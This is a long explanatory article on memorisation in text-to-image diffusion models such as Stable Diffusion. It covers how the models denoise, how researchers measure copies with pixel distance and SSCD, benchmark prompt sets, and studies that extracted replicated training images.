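# Memorisation and copying in text-to-image diffusion models

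## How does a text-to-image diffusion model make a picture?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Its developers train it on a large collection of captioned images so that it can make new ones, but occasionally it reproduces an image from the collection. The training data of Stable Diffusion, an open model released in August 2022, includes a portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz with the caption "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz". In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) prompted the model with only her name and got back almost the same photograph. On their measure of pixel distance, where 0 is an exact match, the two pictures are 0.031 apart.

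Researchers use "memorisation" to mean a model's ability to reproduce a particular training image, or a distinctive part of one, more closely than a shared subject would explain. The Lotz picture is a replica, a generated image that nearly matches one whole training image. Copying matters for privacy because image collections from the web include pictures that nobody meant to make public, such as medical images of several patients, and a model could disclose these by reproducing them. It matters for copyright because a replica of a photographer's or artist's work may be an unlicensed copy.

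A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. It does not look anything up in a folder of photographs when it runs, so it seems odd at first that the steps can end on a photograph that already exists. The explanation depends on what the network learns to do.

### Adding noise and taking it away

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe on which Stable Diffusion builds. An image is a long list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, which they scale to run from −1 to 1. They mix it with Gaussian noise, random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ the noise and $t$ the noise level, the noisy image is

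$$x_t = x_0\,\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t} + \epsilon\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at level 1 to almost 0 at level 1,000. At the last level, the weight on the original image is about 0.006, so almost none of it remains.

If a pixel has the value 0.5 and its noise is −1, then at the level where $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, about a fifth of the way up the scale, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2.

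The network, or denoiser, receives the noisy image and the noise level and has to predict the noise. Training repeats one exercise: pick an image, pick a level at random, draw some noise, mix, let the network predict, and adjust its weights to shrink the squared error. In symbols, training minimises the average

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

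where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. Ho and colleagues derived this loss from a more elaborate one and then threw away its weighting terms. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs, the simplification cut the FID, a standard quality score where lower is better, from 13.51 to 3.17.

Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the image, because anyone who knows the noise can solve the mixing formula for $x_0$. Suppose the network guesses that the noise in the pixel above is −0.8, when it is actually −1. The squared error is 0.04, and the guess implies a clean value of (−0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) / 0.8 = 0.35 instead of the correct 0.5. Training therefore always consists of recovering a training image from a noisy version of it, and nothing in the loss rewards originality.

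When an image is very noisy, many different clean images could have produced it. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of those clean images, weighted by how likely each one is. An average of many portraits is blurry, so a model cannot turn pure noise into a good picture in a single prediction.

Generation therefore goes gradually. The sampler, the procedure that runs the network, draws an image of pure noise and works down from the highest level to the lowest. At each level it computes

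$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z,\qquad b_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,/\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ belongs to a single step, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to that step. The formula subtracts a small part of the predicted noise and rescales the result. At every step except the last, it then adds a little fresh noise $z$, scaled by $\sigma_t$. The broad layout of the picture settles before the detail. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, but faster samplers now use about 50. A number called the seed fixes the random starting noise, and with an ordinary prompt a new seed gives a new picture.

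There is another way to describe the same procedure, and much of the theory of memorisation uses it. The score is the direction in which a noisy image should move to become more probable, or formally the gradient of the log-probability. As Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, explain, a trained denoiser estimates it, up to sign and scale:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) \approx -\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)$$

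Removing the predicted noise moves the image towards images to which the model assigns a high probability. When the model produces a replica, the process ends at a training image or very close to one.

### Working on a compressed image

Denoising takes a lot of computation when the network has to process every pixel at every step. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that the strongest pixel-based models of the time took between 150 and 1,000 GPU-days to train. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues reduced the computation by first training two other networks: an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder that turns a latent back into an image. The diffusion model then learns to denoise latents. The formulas are the same, with the latent $z$ in place of the image $x$,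 and the decoder runs once, after the last denoising step.

According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, the encoder shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers for each position. An image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour channels, or 786,432 numbers, becomes a latent of 64 by 64 by 4, or 16,384 numbers, which is a 48-fold reduction.

According to the model card, the compression also loses information. Even if the denoiser perfectly reproduced the latent of a training photograph, the decoder would return a slightly different picture, so a replica from Stable Diffusion is nearly exact at best.

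### How the prompt gets in

The process described so far doesn't control what the picture shows. To steer it, Stable Diffusion first passes the prompt through a text encoder, which turns words into lists of numbers (vectors). The first versions use the text half of CLIP, a pair of OpenAI networks introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP learns from batches of 32,768 images and their captions. Training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from the vectors of the other captions in the batch.

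The encoder splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a start token and an end token. It computes each token's vector from that token and the ones before it, so an early word's vector contains no information about later words, while the end token's vector can reflect the whole prompt. CLIP's training uses the end token's vector to represent the entire text and sets no separate targets for the other vectors.

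Stable Diffusion uses all the vectors the text encoder produces, one for each of 77 positions. Together they are called the text embedding. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) sorts the positions into four kinds: start, prompt, end and padding. Padding fills whatever room the prompt leaves. A prompt of five tokens occupies positions 2 to 6, between the start token at 1 and the end token at 7, and the remaining 70 positions are padding. In Stable Diffusion v1.4 the padding is the end token repeated, so most of a short prompt's embedding consists of near-copies of a single vector.

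The text embedding reaches the picture through cross-attention, layers inside the denoiser that let every region of the latent draw on every position of the text. Rombach and colleagues write the operation as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each region of the latent supplies a query, a row of $Q$. Each text position supplies a key and a value, rows of $K$ and $V$. The layer takes the dot product of a region's query with each key to get a score for that text position, and divides the scores by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in each query, to keep them in a reasonable range. The softmax function converts the scaled scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With three text positions, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The region receives the average of the values, weighted by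 these numbers.

Each cross-attention layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, in units called attention heads, and combines the results (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*). Different heads can respond to different things in the prompt, which matters for tracing copies. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the prompt enters the denoiser only through these layers, so if the words "Ann Graham Lotz" produce a copy of a photograph, they do so through these layers.

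### Exaggerating the prompt

A model with cross-attention alone follows its prompt rather loosely. Ho and Salimans strengthened the prompt's influence without training a separate image classifier, which an earlier method had required. They randomly blank out some captions during training, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a caption. CompVis blanked out 10% of captions in the last stage of training v1.4.

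At each step of generation the sampler then runs the denoiser twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty one, and exaggerates the difference. This is classifier-free guidance. In the form that Lian and colleagues use,

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + w\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\bigr)$$

where $w$ is the guidance scale. Consider just two of the numbers in a latent. Without the prompt the network predicts noise of 0.2 and 0.5; with the prompt it predicts 0.3 and 0.5. At a scale of 7.5, the value in CompVis' example code, the guided prediction for the first number is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.95. The second stays at 0.5, because the prompt made no difference there. A small nudge from the text has become a large one, well outside the range of either prediction.

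Papers define the guidance scale $w$ differently. In the formula above, $w = 1$ means no extra guidance. Ho and Salimans write $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$, so $w = 0$ means no extra guidance, and a scale of 6.5 in their formula corresponds to the 7.5 in the example.

Raising the guidance scale makes individual pictures look better but reduces the variety among them. The gap between the predictions made with and without the prompt is also useful for studying copying, because it tends to be unusually large when a prompt triggers a memorised image.

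### Stable Diffusion and its public training data

Many image generators of the period work in much the same way, but most of what researchers know about copying comes from one family, Stable Diffusion, because of its training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a collection that the non-profit organisation LAION built from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in *LAION-5B*. They looked for images with alt-text, the words that a web page supplies in case a picture cannot load, and used those words as captions. They then discarded every pair whose image and text were scored as a poor match by CLIP. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion have English text. These captions are often page titles or keywords, and the one on the Lotz portrait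 reads like a title.

CompVis trained on the English part and then on subsets with larger and better-looking pictures. Carlini and colleagues report that the resulting model has 890 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and was trained on 160 million images. According to the model card, nobody removed duplicates from the data beforehand, and there is "some degree of memorization" for duplicated images. The card also links to a tool that let anyone search the collection.

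The evidence of copying depends on being able to search the training data. A picture from a closed model may look like a known photograph, but an outsider cannot check whether the photograph was in the training set, or how many times. Schuhmann and colleagues argue that closed datasets in general make proper investigation very hard or impossible. Stable Diffusion's training data is public, so Carlini and colleagues could use its captions as prompts and compare the output with the original images. The weights are public too, so researchers can examine the attention layers as the model runs, or change a text embedding and see how that affects the copy.

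Access to LAION-5B has since become harder. The dataset contains links and captions but not the images themselves, as LAION (2023) pointed out when the Stanford Internet Observatory found that some of the links led to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version with 5.5 billion pairs in August 2024. Researchers must state their affiliation before they can download it (LAION, 2024). Anyone checking a suspected copy also needs a working link or a saved copy of the image.

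Researchers still usually test on the old models. Kim and No call Stable Diffusion v1.4 the canonical benchmark and write that newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX have not been systematically examined. In late 2026, Lian and colleagues still ran their main tests on v1.4 and v2.0, using 500 and 219 memorised prompts respectively. A memorised prompt is one known to make the model reproduce a training image. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, used the same two models and added DeepFloyd IF, which has a different text encoder and works on pixels.

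This shared test bed makes results easy to compare, but it is a narrow base for general claims about image generators. Small design changes can substantially affect copying. For example, Stable Diffusion v2.1 no longer fills its padding with the end token, and Kim and No found far fewer exact copies in it.

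## How is a copy recognised and measured?

People can recognise a copy by comparing it with the original, but they cannot compare millions of generated pictures and training images by eye. Researchers therefore score how similar two pictures are and call the pair a copy if the score passes a cut-off. Papers use different similarity measures and cut-offs, so the same model can appear to copy more in one paper than in another.

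### Extraction and memorisation

In research on language models, a text counts as memorised if the model returns it word for word. An exact match is too strict for large images, since compression alone changes almost every pixel. Carlini and colleagues therefore asked for closeness instead. In their definition, a training image $x$ is extractable from a model $f_\theta$ if some efficient algorithm $A$ can use the model to produce an image $\hat{x} = A(f_\theta)$ with

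$$\ell(x,\hat{x}) \le \delta$$

Here $\ell$ is a distance measure and $\delta$ is the cut-off. The algorithm may use the caption but not $x$ itself, because an algorithm given $x$ could simply return it.

Their second definition accounts for duplicates. An image is $(k,\ell,\delta)$-eidetically memorised if it is extractable and the training set contains at most $k$ images within distance $\delta$ of it. A logo with 300 near-identical copies in the data can meet the definition for $k = 300$ but not for $k = 100$. Carlini and colleagues consider memorisation at low $k$ the more serious privacy risk. Copying is less surprising when $k$ is high, but can still be a problem if the picture is under copyright.

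Both definitions leave $\ell$ and $\delta$ open, and *SolidMark* (2025) argues that memorisation still has no precise mathematical definition. For $\ell$, Carlini and colleagues mostly use the root-mean-square difference between two images $a$ and $b$ of $d$ numbers each:

$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

If a quarter of the numbers differ by 0.2 and the rest agree, the distance is √(0.25 × 0.04) = 0.1.

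Saving a picture as a JPEG at quality level 50 moves it about 0.02 from the original on average. The replica of the Lotz portrait is not much further from its original, at 0.031. Carlini and colleagues set the cut-off for extraction at 0.15, and used a tighter one of 0.1 to count near-duplicates in the training data. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable picture whose four nearest training images were all more than 0.3 away. By their definition this picture is not memorised, although they note that new pictures of a real person can also harm that person's privacy. Checking by hand, they found 13 more near-copies above the 0.15 cut-off, so it isn't a natural boundary.

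### Grey backgrounds and blue skies

Pixel distance averages over the whole picture, so a large plain area can hide a difference that matters. Carlini and colleagues had this problem when they compared pictures generated from the same prompt with different seeds, looking for prompts that kept giving the same result. Many unrelated pictures were counted as close matches because they had the same grey background.

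To fix this, they cut each 512-by-512 picture into 16 square tiles, measured the distance between corresponding tiles, and kept the largest value. Suppose two pictures are identical except in one tile, where every pixel value differs by 0.4. The ordinary distance is √(0.16 / 16) = 0.1, which is low enough to count as a copy, but the tiled distance is 0.4. They used the tiled distance only to flag possible copies, and confirmed each one against the training image with the ordinary distance.

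Tiles don't help when the whole picture is plain. When Carlini and colleagues tried a very strict distance cut-off of 0.05 on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, nearly every image that passed was a blue sky or a green landscape. One generated sky was only 0.06 from its nearest training image, but it wasn't a copy, since it was about as close to many other skies. Another generated picture was slightly farther from its nearest training image, at 0.07, but it was a copy, and almost all the other training images were more than 0.2 away.

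They therefore judged each picture against its own surroundings:

$$\ell(\hat{x},x;S) = \frac{\ell_2(\hat{x},x)}{\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y\in S}\ell_2(\hat{x},y)}$$

$S$ holds the $n = 50$ training images nearest to the generated picture $\hat{x}$, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the average distance to those 50 images is 0.07 for the sky and 0.2 for the copy, the sky scores 0.06 / (0.5 × 0.07) = 1.7 and the copy scores 0.07 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.7. Other reasonable values of $\alpha$ and $n$ changed the number of copies detected by up to 30%.

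A small shift or change of scale can also produce a large measured distance between an obvious copy and its original. Stable Diffusion trains on square crops, so a replica of a wide photograph may show any part of it, and a fair comparison must cover every crop position.

### SSCD, the usual measure

Most later work uses SSCD, a copy-detection network that Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*. They built it at Meta for content moderation, where a platform has to recognise a banned picture when somebody uploads it again as a screenshot or with a caption added. They count two images as copies if both come from the same two-dimensional source, so two tourists' photographs of the same tower are not copies.

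During training, the network receives two altered versions of each image. These may be cropped, blurred, recoloured, rotated, compressed or overlaid with text or emoji, and sometimes have a rectangle from another image pasted in. The network turns each version into a descriptor, a list of numbers scaled to length 1. Training pulls the two descriptors of one image together and pushes those of different images apart. An extra term in the loss spreads the descriptors evenly by pushing each one away from its nearest neighbour. A given distance then means roughly the same thing for different kinds of picture, so a single cut-off works better than it does with raw pixels.

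The similarity of two images is the dot product of their descriptors, $z_a^\top z_b$. It is 1 when the descriptors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated.

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, compared ten image-matching networks on ten datasets. They made five of the datasets themselves from partial copies, for example by cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it into another. SSCD did best on these five. On one set of pasted objects, SSCD scored 67 and CLIP 20 in mean average precision, where 100 means that the true sources always top the list of matches.

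Using one descriptor per picture works poorly for partial copies. Somepalli and colleagues give the example of a generated picture that combines a car from one photograph with a tree from another. A good detector should place the picture's descriptor close to those of both photographs. But two descriptors that are both close to a third can't be far from each other, so the detector would also have to treat the photographs as similar, even though they share nothing. Measures that compare pictures region by region avoid this problem.

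Papers also use different SSCD thresholds for counting an image as a copy. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) and *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) use 0.7. Kim and No use 0.5 and call it the most rigorous threshold in earlier studies. The lower threshold is a stricter test of a mitigation, because more of the remaining output counts as copied, but meeting it is weaker evidence that a particular picture is a copy.

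Kowalczuk and colleagues measured how closely images from Stable Diffusion v1.4 matched training images. Images generated from memorised prompts scored about 0.90, and those from other training prompts scored about 0.17. The team then adjusted text embeddings to steer the model towards images it had not memorised. The results scored about 0.48 but were still clearly different from their targets, so a score around 0.5 can come from a picture that merely resembles the original.

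Unrelated pictures of the same subject score slightly above zero on average, because SSCD also responds to meaning. Hong, Oh and Sung (2024), in *MemBench*, estimated this baseline by searching Google Images for memorised prompts and comparing the results with the memorised images. The average score was 0.088, which they propose as the target for any mitigation.

SSCD is least reliable for template copying, where the model reproduces a layout but changes the colours or pattern. Kowalczuk and colleagues report that SSCD fails to measure this correctly, because those changes lower the score even though the layout is still copied. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) points out that SSCD is also unprepared for the fine structures in medical scans, because it was trained on ordinary photographs. In *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware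 Prompt Augmentation*, Chen, Vice and colleagues (2026) combine local patches, overall meaning and texture in one detector, and report that it beats measures that use only one of these. SSCD is still the standard, and Lian and colleagues used it in November 2026.

### Webster's prompts

To compare methods, researchers also need a shared list of memorised prompts. Most use the one from Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*. Webster started with the captions of the two million most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, picked out suspects with a quick test of the model's first denoising step, and gave the confirmed copies one of three labels:

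- **Matching verbatim:** the generated picture matches the training image that belongs to the prompt.
- **Retrieval verbatim:** it matches a training image with a different caption, which Webster found by searching the collection.
- **Template verbatim:** it matches a training image once a mask hides the part that varies, such as the colour of a carpet in a shop's catalogue.

Matching and retrieval verbatims are replicas, and template verbatims are template copying. For the templates, Webster computed

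$$\min_{j,k}\;\lVert m\odot(y_k-g_j)\rVert^2$$

where $g_j$ is the picture from seed $j$, $y_k$ is one of the most similar training images, and $m$ is a mask with 0 where the picture may vary and 1 elsewhere. Taking the minimum over seeds catches copies that appear only after a few tries. Webster's cut-off was 0.12 on the squared error, which is not on the same scale as Carlini and colleagues' 0.15. Webster removed false matches such as plain textures by hand, but acknowledges that the labels miss some obvious copies with a slightly different crop.

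The list for Stable Diffusion v1 has 500 prompts, and *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* describes all of them as producing pictures with an SSCD score above 0.7. This is hard to reconcile with Kim and No's report that Webster labelled only 345 of the 500 as copies. They count 86 matching, 30 retrieval and 219 template verbatims, which add up to 335 and leave ten unexplained. They also found that some of the 500 prompts produce copies only with certain seeds, and that others produce degraded or unrelated pictures.

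The usable set is often smaller still. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (2024) could compare only 454 of the 500 with their training images, because the other training images were no longer accessible. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) kept 70 of Webster's matching examples and 24 of the template examples after removing duplicates and mismatched captions.

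Kim and No built a stricter set. They kept the 86 matching prompts and added 372 from MemBench, each of which had to reproduce a single training image with an SSCD score of at least 0.5 on ten seeds. Their proposed mitigation lowered the average score to 0.08 on these 458 prompts, but only to 0.39 on Webster's full 500. The stricter set is cleaner, but it leaves out the template copies that SSCD has trouble recognising, because the prompts were selected partly by SSCD score.

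The list for Stable Diffusion 2 has 219 prompts, and Kim and No report that only 4 are exact matches and 215 are templates. Papers use the list for both v2.0 and v2.1; *Broken Memories* (2026) and *JaRS* (2026) use it for v2.1. A low average SSCD score on these prompts is weak evidence that a mitigation works, because nearly all of them lead to template copies, which SSCD measures badly.

### MemBench

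Hong and colleagues wanted a larger test set but had no access to LAION's data, so they searched for prompts without it. Their program starts with a row of blank words and repeatedly replaces one of them. A language model suggests candidates, and the program favours those that increase the gap between the denoiser's predictions with and without the prompt. For each promising prompt, they generated 100 pictures and looked for a cluster of at least 20 that SSCD rated as alike. They then used a reverse image search to look for the source on the web, and a person checked the match. Because they searched the web rather than the training set, a match does not strictly prove that the model was trained on that particular file.

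They also made many variants of the prompts they had found and of Webster's. As a result, MemBench has far more prompts than pictures:

| Model | Prompts in MemBench | Distinct images in MemBench | Distinct images in Webster's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 3,000 | 151 | 111 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 1,500 | 55 | 25 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 309 | 51 | 17 |
| Realistic Vision | 1,352 | 148 | 119 |

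Hong and colleagues made these counts, treating pictures with the same layout as one image. The 3,000 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 include about 20 per image, so they are not 3,000 independent tests. A method that happens to work on one often-repeated image can improve its average score considerably.

MemBench also measures whether a mitigation makes images worse, by scoring how well they match their prompts and how good they look. It includes ordinary prompts that don't cause copying. Without these checks, a method could get an excellent SSCD score by producing noise.

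Without mitigation, only 45% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion v1.4 made from MemBench's prompts had an SSCD score above 0.5. Some seeds may not have produced the copy, and some copies may be templates that SSCD scored too low, but the percentage doesn't show how many pictures fall into each group.

### Starting from the image

A photographer who wants to know whether a model has memorised a picture may not know which prompt would reproduce it. In *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that generating many pictures without finding it proves little, because the right noise or prompt may never have been tried, so they work backwards from the image instead.

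Their method looks for a bell-curve distribution of starting noise, with its own mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each number in the latent, from which the model always reproduces the image. Among such distributions it tries to find the one closest to the ordinary noise that generation starts from. The distance between them is the memorisation score:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-\log\sigma_i^2-1\right)$$

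A number that keeps the usual mean of 0 and variance of 1 adds nothing to the sum, and one whose mean has to move to 1 adds 0.5. The higher the score, the more unusual the noise must be to produce the copy, so a low score means that ordinary noise is likely to produce it.

The input must stay close to ordinary noise, because an unrestricted search can make a model reproduce almost anything. Ma and colleagues found the same problem with prompts when they adjusted the text vectors without limits and could make any image look memorised. They then added a penalty that kept the vectors near the size of those for real words. With this penalty, the model reproduced 66 of 78 memorised images from Webster's work after the search adjusted one token, and 2 more after it adjusted two. It reproduced the other 10 only with some seeds, and it reproduced none of 100 ordinary images.

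They also recovered actual words. For one image whose caption resembles a podcast title, "limits business podcast" was enough to reproduce it, while "businesses limits podcast" failed. Kowalczuk and colleagues limit the number of search steps instead of size. They stop searching for a text embedding after 50 steps, because reliably reproducing an arbitrary image that the model had not memorised took more than 500.

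These searches use the target image, so they don't count as extraction under Carlini and colleagues' definition. They can show that a model reproduces a picture unusually easily, but not that someone without the picture could extract it.

In *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (2026), Man, Wei and Chen test a model by retraining it. They collect pictures similar to the one in question, train one copy of the model to learn them and another to unlearn them, and measure how far each copy's output moves from the original model's. They treat a large shift as a sign that the original had learned the content. On four models their scores reached an average AUC above 80%, meaning that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one more than four times in five. This is not accurate enough to settle a dispute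 about a single picture. The test also compares CLIP vectors for a whole subject, such as a person's face or a building, so it can give a high score to a model that has learned the subject well without copying any particular photograph.

### Reading a memorisation rate

Kowalczuk and colleagues define the memorisation rate as the share of known memorised images that the model still reproduces, with an SSCD score above 0.7, on at least one of ten seeds. For unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4, the rate is 0.98 on the replicas in their test set. This is not the share of the model's pictures that are copies, even for these prompts, because one match in ten seeds is enough for an image to count. The researchers chose the prompts because they cause copying, and the figure is mainly useful as a baseline for mitigations.

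Counting a training image as copied if any of ten seeds reproduces it also gives a higher rate than counting the share of generated images that are copies. If each seed had an independent 10% chance of producing a copy, about one generated image in ten would be a copy, but the rate under the any-of-ten rule would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The higher figure is relevant to an owner who wants the picture never to appear, but it is misleading as an estimate of what users usually see.

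An average SSCD score doesn't show how many pictures are copies. An average of 0.5 could mean that every picture somewhat resembles its original, or that half are replicas scoring 0.9 and half are unrelated pictures scoring 0.1.

Any rate also depends on which images and prompts the researchers tested. Somepalli and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's output with 12 million of about two billion training images, and they expect their figure is too low. Webster's prompts come from the most duplicated images, so they provide little evidence about images that appear only once. A rate of zero after a mitigation means only that the listed prompts, with the seeds tried, no longer produce images above the cut-off, and a different wording might still reproduce the training image.

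## How often do models produce near-exact replicas?

Replicas are rare, even when researchers look for them where they are most likely. In a 2023 study, Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million images with Stable Diffusion v1.4, using the captions of heavily duplicated training images, and found that the model had copied about 100 of them. A second search of the first Stable Diffusion model, using a much faster method, found a similar number. Stable Diffusion 2 copies far fewer whole images. For most later generators, nobody has published a search that could show how often they produce replicas.

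### A search through 175 million pictures

Carlini and colleagues began with the images they thought most likely to be copied, those with many near-duplicates in the training data. Finding these was a large job because the 160 million training images form about 13 quadrillion pairs, and each image consists of 786,432 numbers. The team therefore used CLIP to reduce each image to a vector of 512 numbers, which cut the computation for each comparison by a factor of more than 1,500. They counted two images as near-duplicates if their vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. They then used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images as prompts.

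For each caption, they generated 500 pictures, each from different random noise. To make this practical, they used a sampler with fewer, larger steps, which was about ten times faster but gave slightly worse pictures.

They then had to pick out the copies without looking at the training images, as their definition of extraction requires. If several seeds give almost the same picture, the model is probably reproducing something. For each caption, the team linked every two of the 500 pictures that were nearly identical on the tiled distance, then looked for a clique, a group in which every picture is linked to every other. They flagged a caption if it had a clique of 10 or more pictures. For example, they would flag a caption if 12 of its pictures showed the same face against the same background, even if the other 488 all differed. They chose the threshold of 10 by hand to keep false alarms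 at an acceptable level.

The researchers compared the suspected copies with the originals only at the end. They found 94 training images that the model had reproduced within their distance cut-off of 0.15. They also inspected the 1,000 highest-ranked pictures by eye and found 13 more near-copies, for a total of 107. When they ranked the suspected copies by how similar the pictures in each clique were, they identified 50 copied images with no false alarms. Going far enough down the ranking to include every copy brought in false alarms, but more than half of the suspected copies were still real copies.

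Most of the copied images (58%) are photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject. Another 17% show products for sale, 14% are logos or posters, and the rest are other art and graphics. Carlini and colleagues warn that a model trained on medical images would probably leak medical images instead.

They also looked up the terms under which the originals had appeared online. About 35% carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free reuse. Another 61% had no notice of their own, but the website's terms may protect them, as with product photographs in an online shop. Several had a Creative Commons licence that requires reusers to credit the creator, and the model can reproduce these pictures without doing so.

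### Why the count is not a rate

Dividing 94 copied images by 350,000 captions gives about one copy per 3,700 captions. This ratio is not the chance that a Stable Diffusion user generates a copy.

The captions belong to the most duplicated images in the collection, which Carlini and colleagues expected to be orders of magnitude more likely to be memorised than images that appear once. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates. The prompts were also exact training captions, while most people write their own. Both choices raise the figure. A user's own words can still produce a copy, as when the model reproduced the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz from her name alone.

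The figure also counts captions, and the model generated 500 pictures for each one. If each of the 94 captions produced between 10 and 500 copies, then between 940 and 47,000 of the 175 million pictures were copies, or between about one in 190,000 and one in 3,700.

Other features of the search push the count down. Suppose the model copies a certain image with one seed in a hundred. Generating 500 pictures from its caption would produce about five copies, usually too few to form the clique of 10 that the search needs to detect it. The distance measure also misses copies with a shifted crop, and the search left out every training image below the top 350,000. So 94 is a minimum for the number of images that Stable Diffusion v1.4 can reproduce, and is weak evidence of how often it does so in daily use.

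Somepalli and colleagues are often cited for a higher figure, that between 0.5% and 2% of generated images duplicate training data. But they mostly measured looser resemblance, while Carlini and colleagues counted only near-exact copies, so the two results are compatible.

A more recent experiment comes closer to measuring how often a model copies when it isn't prompted towards a memorised image. In *SIDE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 512,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion v1.5, without any prompt or other condition, and compared them with images the model was already known to memorise. The share of matches was 0.000%, which, allowing for rounding, means at most two pictures, even though they counted any SSCD score of 0.4 or more as a match.

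They then sorted a batch of the model's own pictures into clusters of similar images and fine-tuned a small add-on to the network to steer it towards one cluster at a time. Of another 512,000 pictures made this way, 0.131% (about 670) had an SSCD score above 0.6 with a known memorised image, but they copied only about 30 different images. An older steering method, which uses a separate classifier, produced about 490 matches to about 15 different images.

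Without prompts to steer the model, copies of these images almost never appeared. But people do use prompts, and the comparison covered only images that earlier researchers had found, so the experiment doesn't give a rate for ordinary use either. Estimating that rate would require generating images from a large random sample of the prompts people actually type and checking them against the whole training set.

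### Imagen and the unusual images

Carlini and colleagues also tested Imagen, Google's text-to-image model with 2 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Stable Diffusion. Its developers had written that they did not find overfitting to be a problem. Part of Imagen's training data is private, so Carlini's team described the results without showing the copied pictures.

To save computation, the researchers tested Imagen on only the 1,000 most duplicated images, again generating 500 pictures for each caption. Imagen reproduced 23 of the 1,000, or 2.3%. They call this significantly higher than the rate for Stable Diffusion, but the comparison is uneven because the Imagen captions came from the top of the duplication ranking, while the 350,000 captions for Stable Diffusion reached much further down. If 23 of Stable Diffusion's 94 copied images were among its own 1,000 most duplicated,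 the two models would have the same rate for those images.

A search of duplicated images cannot find copies of images that appear only once in the training data, which are the greater privacy risk. The second comparison, which is fairer, therefore used outliers, images unlike anything else in the collection. Earlier research on other neural networks had found outliers to be more vulnerable. The team used CLIP to represent each training image as 512 numbers, scored it by its average distance from its 1,000 nearest neighbours, and tried to extract the images with the highest scores.

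Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual images in its training data, and all three appeared there only once. Stable Diffusion, tested with the same method, reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual training images.

| Model | Images tried | Copied |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 350,000 most duplicated | 94 (107 with inspection by eye) |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 10,000 most unusual | 0 |
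| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 |

The three Imagen copies show that a text-to-image model can memorise a picture that has only one entry in its training data. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Imagen copies more because it is larger and was trained for longer on a smaller dataset. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters, because it compared only two models and they differ in all three ways.

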